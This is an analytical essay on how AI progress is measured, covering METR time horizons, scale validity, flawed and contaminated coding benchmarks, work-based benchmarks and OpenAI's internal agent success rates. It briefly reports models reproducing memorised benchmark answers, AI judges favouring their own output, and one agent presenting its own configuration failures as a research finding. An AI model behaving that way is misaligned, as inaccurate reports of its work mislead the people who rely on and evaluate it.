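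Lewis suggests one way that could happen. METR's original suite combines very short tasks, such as choosing a file, with longer ones. The short tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and the graph of raw score against time bends upwards at about 25%. A long task is like a chain of short ones, so by the formula for compounding steps, a small gain in ability should change its success rate more than a short task's. Constant improvement would then appear to speed up once models moved on from the short tasks to the long ones. The Epoch index has a similar change in its mix of tests. Around 2024, developers began "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models", as Lewis puts it, and many new maths, coding and reasoning benchmarks arrived with about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones.

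An odd result supports the idea that the two parts of METR's suite behave differently. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real acceleration would produce much the same patterns. The straight line on WeirdML doesn't settle the question, because it could be explained in either of two ways. Epoch suggests that recent training did not focus on that kind of test, while Lewis suggests that a single benchmark with low discrimination has no seam between benchmarks.

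Kwa and colleagues' early results suggest that the join between short and long tasks doesn't fully explain the apparent speed-up. They first measured models from 2023 and 2024 on the longer tasks alone. Horizons doubled about every six months over the whole period, but about every three months among the 2024 models. The join can't have caused this speed-up, because the short tasks weren't included. The evidence is limited, though, because only two of the models were from 2023.

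*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) found another irregularity in the scale. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. The paper instead estimated the shape of that relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and the resulting curves predicted held-out results better. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the straight line was about right outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

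Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. Horizons from 2023 and 2024 therefore probably exaggerate how much the models improved in those years, which supports Lewis's case. The same finding makes the later gains harder to explain away. From early 2025 to early 2026, the longest horizon METR measured rose from about 1 hour to about 12, doubling every three to four months on the steeper part of the scale. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their measure of difficulty, like Epoch's index, depends on an assumed S-curve. Still, a speed-up on software tasks that remains after this correction is unlikely to come only from the mix of tests, though its size is unknown.

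### Faster again after October 2025?

METR also looked for acceleration inside Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. These figures come from thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that speeds up the development of better AI).

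A 2024 seam in the index can't explain a change in late 2025, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on the index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with the pace having doubled, although METR found them hard to interpret. But outsiders can't check whether the mix of benchmarks in Anthropic's index shifted around the same time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

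Other developers' results could help show whether a bend in the trend comes from the scale or from a real change of pace. If the scale causes it, every developer's trend should bend at the same score, even if their models reach that score at different times. If AI tools or new training methods sped up the work, each developer's trend should bend at about the time it adopted them, whatever its score was then.

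### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The human times are also uncertain, and every horizon depends on them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis in November 2026 with this uncertainty included. If all the times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

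An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between them. If the true values are 2.3 times the published ones, then horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which still double at each step. Such an error also matters less to forecasts than it seems to. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

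Errors that vary with task length change the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using the time estimates that came with it, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for recent models on the researchers' own tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep.

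ErnestScribbler describes one such error that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than the records show. The published horizons for the best models would be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. So the reanalysis makes the trend more credible than any single horizon. It doesn't address the objection from Lewis, who accepts the trend in hours but disputes what it implies about ability.

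### Which claims survive a change of scale?

An order-preserving change of scale, such as taking logarithms, keeps higher scores higher but can stretch some parts of the axis and squeeze others. If a benchmark only ranks models, any such change is as legitimate as the original scale, so only claims that hold under all of them are safe. Some claims hold under a smaller class of changes, which only move the zero or resize the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

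| Claim about ability | Survives any order-preserving change | Survives a new zero and unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Yes | Yes |
| One company reached this level six months after another | Yes | Yes |
| The best model has not improved since June | Yes | Yes |
| The latest step was larger than the one before | No | Yes |
| Progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | No | Yes |
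| Models are twice as capable as last year | No | No |
| Ability doubles every 3.6 months | No | No |

The 1.9 for Anthropic's models holds only if the index is an interval scale. Otherwise, the axis could be stretched in some places and squeezed in others until the company's record became a straight line. This works for any series of scores that keeps rising, so the claim that progress has been steady is no safer than the claim that it has sped up. The claim that AI is hitting a wall is no safer either, unless scores have stopped rising altogether.

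The claim in the last row holds for hours, which have a true zero and a fixed size, but not for ability. "The horizon on these tasks doubles every 3.6 months" and "models complete half of the 12-hour tasks in this suite" can each be true or false regardless of what ability is. Both claims are narrower than what people usually want to know.

The date on which a model first reaches some level is the same on every scale, but a forecast of that date depends on the scale, because forecasting means extending a line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 167 hours in September 2027, while one that grows at the present rate of about five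 hours a month reaches it in early 2029. METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the horizons of 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did.

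## Why take benchmark tasks from real activities?

METR measures progress in working hours, a unit that people already use. Most benchmark scores have no such unit. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of 300 hard maths problems, so a score of 50% means that a model solved 150 of them. If the next model solves 60 more, the score rises by 20 points. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum essay, points out that the same rise could mean the model became much better at maths in general or picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems happened to need.

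A plateau is just as ambiguous. Models may have stopped improving, or the designers may have included few problems slightly harder than those models can already solve.

### Units and thresholds from outside the test

Real work is already measured in units such as hours and dollars, so a benchmark built from it doesn't have to invent its own. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the marketplace Upwork had already completed, with outputs ranging from documents to video and 3D models. Each project includes the brief, the freelancer's finished work, the hours it took and the price. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. An AI system succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

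The client's decision also supplies a threshold. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $200 for a project. An attempt by an AI system costs $5, and checking the result costs $40. If the work is unusable, the client pays the freelancer after all. With a success rate of p, the average cost is 45 + 200(1 − p), so the AI system saves money only if

p > 45 / 200 = 22.5%

| Success rate | Average saving per project | Projects worth sending to the AI system |
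|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$25 | None |
| 20% | −$5 | None |
| 30% | $15 | All |
| 40% | $35 | All |
| 50% | $55 | All |

The success rate rises by 10 points in every row, but the client goes from using AI for nothing to using it for everything when the rate rises from 20% to 30%. That jump is worth reporting, especially to the freelancer, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

The threshold also depends on the client. If checking cost $100 instead of $40, the success rate would have to pass 52.5%. In a market where checking costs vary, the use of AI would rise gradually, as a benchmark score does when its items vary in difficulty.

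A designer who uses natural units must still choose how to calculate the score. Half of the index's projects cost $200 or less, so a model that completed only the cheaper half would succeed on 50% of the projects but earn at most 17% of the money. The index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as a saving of zero, though a real client would have paid for the attempt and for checking it. At a 10% success rate, this measure gives a small saving, while the client in the example loses $25 per project.

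### When a score measures something else

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a score alone measures only how a model did on one dataset, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to display everything in the world. Its rooms hold an arbitrary selection, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

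One way to check validity is to compare how tests rank models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and often found no such difference. Sometimes tests with the same answer format ranked models more similarly than tests of the same concept did. BBQ-accuracy, a measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. It is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

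Given these results, a rise in a "reasoning" score is weak evidence that reasoning in particular has improved. The results don't prove that the tests are invalid, though, because reasoning and knowledge may improve together.

Drawing tasks from real work doesn't always solve the problem, even though the test then contains the activity that people care about. SWE-bench Verified is an example. Its tasks are real problem reports from open-source software projects, and a model passes if its change to the code satisfies tests that it can't see. To choose the 500 tasks, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the result as a more reliable test of the ability to solve real-world software issues.

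In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the score. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a working solution that used another name failed.
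- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One original code change had fixed three problems, but the task description covered only one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

Together, these add up to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That may partly be because scores were already close to this limit, so the small gain doesn't necessarily mean that progress in AI coding had slowed.

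Some models could pass flawed tasks because they had memorised the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning named the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for memorised details, and found some in all three companies' models. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

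Flawed tests lower the score and memorised answers raise it, so the errors can partly cancel out. They also interact, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply the function name the tests require, while a model that solves the problem by itself has no way to look it up. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training, but did not estimate how many points this added. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may also have a strategic motive for retiring it, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. The flawed tests are public, though, so anyone can check OpenAI's claims about them.

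OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then found similar faults in it. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. One likely reason is that some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass them.

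OpenAI traces many of these faults to where the tasks came from. Programmers had settled the details in long discussions and written tests to check one particular change. The tests worked well for that purpose, but they were a poor way to grade someone who had not seen the discussion. A project's maintainers could have accepted a correct fix with a different function name, so the benchmark used real tasks but not the maintainers' standard for accepting a fix.

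### The case against real tasks

Realistic tasks take a lot of work to collect and grade. Scale AI began with 550 freelance projects and kept 240, and people have to judge the results because automated systems can't yet do it. Scale AI uses 230 of those projects for scoring, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. An abstract test with thousands of short questions can detect much smaller gains.

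Tasks taken from real work can also become outdated quickly. The dates in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* show that SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five months as OpenAI's recommended replacement. Records of real work are often public, so the answers can end up in training data. Keeping new tasks private helps, but outsiders then can't inspect them for faults.

A realistic task also mixes many skills. If a model gets the total wrong in a set of accounts, it may have misread an invoice, included the wrong rows or forgotten to carry a one. A page of addition problems can test carrying on its own. Greg Burnham, whom the Y-axis essay quotes, would ideally simulate the whole task, because exam results that predict practical skill in people may not do so in AI systems. But full simulations need a lot of investment, and until they exist Burnham prefers narrow academic tests because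 he can more easily keep track of what they measure.

Abstract tests can also go beyond current practice. A sample of paid work contains only what people already do and pay for, so it won't include a proof of an open conjecture or a new kind of cyberattack. And if success means that a client would accept the work, the score can stay at zero while a model makes large early gains. That is a serious defect for anyone who needs early warning of a dangerous ability.

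Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on who is grading. *K-Bench* (2026) tests nine models on real requests from scientists and uses three AI models as judges, at least one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also among the nine. Across 1,602 runs, the judges ranked the results in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But two judges scored two models at or above the rubric's threshold of 8, while the third scored none that high.

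### Rankings and levels

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt sees the same contrast between order and level in the history of benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, test questions should be kept secret. Researchers instead put them online and competed on them for years, which should have made the results worthless.

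In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website, Hardt explains that model rankings carried over from one dataset to another but absolute scores did not. ImageNet was the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from it in everything except size, and trained the main models of the period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo describes a related experiment that used new test images for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

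Hardt therefore considers rankings, not scores, to be the main scientific product of benchmarks. He also gives three reasons why language models make even rankings less reliable.

Some models have been trained more than others on the kind of task in the test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) removes much of this advantage by fine-tuning every model on the same examples before testing it. Across 24 benchmarks and 61 models, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put 88% of pairs of models in the same order, up from 76%. However, the method measures a model's potential, and a customer who will use the model without fine-tuning it may care more about the original ranking.

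Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding new models can reverse the order of two existing models whose results haven't changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, so A has the better average rank. Two weak models then enter the ranking, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's remain 2, 2 and 1, so B now has the better average.

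The third problem is that AI judges favour their own output. Statistical corrections based on some human grades can reduce this bias. But when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

Real tasks don't guarantee a stable ranking of AI systems either. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two benchmarks that ask AI systems to make real software run faster. Their official rankings of the same eight submissions differed. Applying one benchmark's scoring rule to the other's results still left 11 of the 28 pairs of submissions in opposite orders.

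Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on 44 occupations. Five models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the new tasks than on the original ones, and Claude Fable 5 moved from last to first. The other four had originally been within 1.5 points of each other, so changes in their order mean little, but Fable 5 had been about 6 points behind.

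*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes to a company. Its ranking of 12 models had a correlation of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and it identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, compared with 67% for a ranking by price. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and leaving out two changes at US banks lowers the correlation to 0.73. Few benchmarks offer this kind of evidence. It supports the order of the models but doesn't show that any of them is good enough to rely on.

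Koyejo, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on emergent abilities, calls a benchmark a compass if it ranks systems correctly and a certificate if it justifies trust in a system. A developer choosing between two training methods needs only a compass, but a claim that clients would accept a model's work requires a certificate, because it depends on how good the work is, not just how the model ranks. Real activities are attractive mainly because they have thresholds, but showing that a system meets a threshold requires measuring its absolute performance, which benchmarks have been worst at. Realistic tasks are necessary for such a claim, but the designer must also show that the pass mark matches what users would accept.

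### Real work is not representative work

A benchmark made only of real tasks can still misrepresent work as a whole. In October 2026, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 work benchmarks with O*NET, the US government's list of occupations and their tasks. An AI judge matched each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and a task counted as covered if it matched at least five prompts.

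| | Total | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18,797 | 924 (5%) |
| Occupations with at least one covered task | 923 | 208 (23%) |
| Computing and mathematical occupations | 36 | 29 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 89 | 12 |
| Education and library occupations | 62 | 9 |

O*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation, but in the 208 occupations counted as covered, the benchmarks cover an average of only four or five. They cover many of the tasks that AI could plausibly affect in lawyers' work, but hardly any in the work of legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

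Mercor has a commercial interest in this gap. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive announced $750 million in new funding to expand the company's evaluation and training business. Some of the 29 benchmarks are Mercor's own, and the company checked the AI judge against human experts only on these. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have nearly solved, and it limited the number of benchmarks per job family. Both choices lower the measured coverage. Mercor acknowledges these limits and calls the results provisional.

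*AI Agents for Human Work* finds that benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on programming, although 92.4% of employment is in other fields. The official list of work tasks, O\*NET, is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* reports that Stanford researchers found the missing tasks in just six occupations, so a benchmark that covered every listed task would still miss part of the work.

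An unrepresentative sample can also produce a misleading jump. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of programming tasks and 20% of all other tasks. It scores 60% on a benchmark where 80% of the tasks are programming, but only 24% if the tasks are weighted by employment. If the next model gains 20 points on programming and nothing elsewhere, the benchmark score rises by 16 points and the weighted score by 1.5.

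## What do benchmarks built on real work show?

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The same model scored 6.3% on Scale AI's Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks take their tasks from paid work and compare the model's output with a professional's.

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based each task on a real piece of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* puts the average task at four to seven hours of expert work. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the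 model wins or ties.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, gives models long assignments in simulated workplaces. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written software changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them into the project. The Epoch Automation Reports test models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Context | Grading and pass standard | Recent result |
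|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work | Supplied with the task | Experts compare it blind with a professional's version | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Client's brief | People judge whether a client would accept it as equal to the freelancer's | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | 14 specialist data companies | Model searches for it | Pass/fail or partial credit, depending on the field | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
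| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | The project's code | Would a maintainer merge it? | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch AI's regular work | Model gathers it | Staff grade by hand, and a pass means meeting every item on a list | No task passed |

The freelance projects average 28.9 hours, at least four times as long as GDPval's tasks, so the pass standard can't account for the whole gap between 84.9% and 6.3%.

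### The brief and the 2,000 files

GDPval gives the model everything it needs along with the request. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted in 2025 that models did well when given the brief, the data and the formatting rules, but less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client really wants.

In GDPx, finding the information is part of the job. Under30CEO describes the benchmark's finance test as a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has up to eight hours and must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above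 zero in finance.

The best model's 12% is an average over three attempts and eleven equally weighted fields, some graded pass/fail and others on a continuous scale, according to menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*. News reports often describe it, not quite accurately, as the share of assignments the model completed. The zeros in law and finance lower the average by only about three points. Without those two fields, Opus 5.5's average would be 12 × 11/9, or about 15%.

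SemiAnalysis found that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and leaving out those three fields would put GPT-6 Astra first in the ranking. The lower scores matter to customers, who can't use work that a filter has blocked, but they are weak evidence about what the models can do. The companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit when a test reveals large gaps in models' abilities.

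### Better than the expert, but not good enough

An expert may prefer a model's memo to a colleague's and still want to rewrite both. The model's memo is then a success if the benchmark measures preference, but a failure if the benchmark requires work that is ready to use.

In this imaginary example, a task has 20 requirements. The human expert meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the grader prefers whichever piece of work meets more of them.

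| Model | Chance of meeting each requirement | Wins or ties against the expert | Meets all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 11% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 58% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% | 54% |

Over the first four models, the preference rate climbs from 11% to 87%, and someone following it would conclude that AI had overtaken the profession. The strict score, in the last column, shows almost no progress until the fourth model. Between models 4 and 5, the strict score more than quadruples, while the preference rate has little room left to rise.

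The expert in this example would also meet all 20 requirements only 1.2% of the time. So an AI's low score on an all-or-nothing test doesn't show that people do better, unless people have taken the same test. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because it compares AI work with work that a freelancer delivered.

Surge AI's benchmark, GDP.pdf, has 100 prompts about complicated documents, such as dosage tables and contracts. Surge AI scored the same outputs under two rules, which isolates the effect of the scoring. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the grading criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 25% of the tasks. If criteria were equally hard and failed independently, about five per task would produce that difference.

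The same contrast appears over time. GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval in September 2025, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. It scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, according to a reader's comment under *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 38.8% | 84.9% | 46.1 | 2.2 |
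| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | 6.3% | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The gain on GDPval is ten times as large as the gain on the Remote Labor Index in points, but scores on the Remote Labor Index grew faster as a ratio. That ratio is uncertain because it compares roughly 4 completed projects with 15.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, who created GDPval, found that leading models were improving roughly linearly on it. In July 2026, One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* described GDPval and time horizons as rising "at a better than exponential rate". That may hold for time horizons, but it can't hold for long on GDPval, since a score of 84.9% cannot double. The graders also add noise. Under30CEO reports that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of tasks, and such disagreement pulls a preference rate towards 50%.

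Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* removes the ceiling by comparing models with one another instead of with people. It converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of d points means an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* gives ratings of 1,846 for Opus 5.5 and 1,735 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the second version of this test. A lead of 111 points means Opus 5.5 should win about 65% of comparisons between the two. Ratings can rise indefinitely, which is useful for ranking models, but a buyer can't tell from them whether either model's work is good enough to use.

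### Would a maintainer merge it?

In software projects, maintainers decide whether a change is good enough to merge. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests instead. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examines how well those tests stand in for maintainers' judgment. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, along with human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

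The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them were already part of the software. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were simply badly written.

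The study shows that a SWE-bench score doesn't measure the share of problems a model would fix to a maintainer's satisfaction. But the half of the work that was turned down wasn't necessarily useless. A human programmer normally gets comments on a rejected change and tries again, which the models couldn't do. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025.

FrontierCode 2.0 applies the stricter standard from the start. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. METR's baseline suggests that even a perfect programmer might not score 100% if maintainers disagree about a third of good human changes.

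### Epoch's own jobs

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI systems to do Ho's job, and they failed every task. The Epoch Automation Reports extend the test to other employees' work. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

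Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It produced most of a report, but the main conclusion was wrong because it presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

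The November round is a direct test of whether a capability index predicts performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. In October, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two tied on the work.

The reliability of the 17-point gap between the two models depends on how consistent it was across the 11 tasks. If it typically varied by 20 points from task to task, its standard error would be 6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it varied by 40 points, the standard error would be 12, and the gap could easily be noise. The tasks also all come from one organisation that does research and writes about it, so the models might rank differently on another employer's tasks.

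None of the six models met the employee standard on any task in November, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This removal partly explains why no model met the employee standard. A benchmark that drops tasks once models can do them will always look unsolved, so the record of progress should include the removed tasks.

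Grading by hand was slow but probably necessary, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

A company that uses its own agents can measure how often they succeed at the jobs staff give them, instead of using a benchmark. OpenAI estimates that its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

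Nobody sets these tasks as a test, so OpenAI has to work out afterwards how long each one was and whether it succeeded. According to its September report, an AI agent classified the sessions, and a task's length is an estimate of how long a human would have taken. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which could greatly distort the success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true one could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

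In the September data, counting only unaided successes also cuts the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks by more than half, because more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. But a researcher who steps in once during a day-long job may still save most of the day.

Success varies widely with the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's results.

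| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average can change when the mix of work changes. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and system code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If it grows to 60%, the overall rate is 57%, although the agents have not improved at either.

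OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise, and its September report contains some evidence that they do. Technical help and run monitoring were among the categories that grew noticeably between January and August, and agents succeed most at these kinds of work. However, researchers also began to delegate longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower the average, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Applying March's mix of work to October's success rates would remove much of the bias, but not the part that comes from researchers picking easier or harder tasks of the same kind.

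An AI classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that assignments that seem complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that records like these show that benchmarks are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours.

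Naam extrapolated those longer figures from scores on the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The METR chart that Naam reproduces ends at 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

OpenAI's figures are a useful check on the shorter ones. METR's curve relating success rate to task length has two unknowns, so the two success rates OpenAI gives for each month are just enough to fit it. The fit here uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

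| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are very rough because they lie far below the shortest task in the calculation. Still, they support Naam's claims that the horizon is minutes long and has grown slowly. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, as it did in METR's measurements, it would have grown almost fourfold between March and October.

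These results depend heavily on using the 80% horizon, though. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in the same seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's longest measured 50% horizon for public models was 27 hours in November, about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, rather than 33 times.

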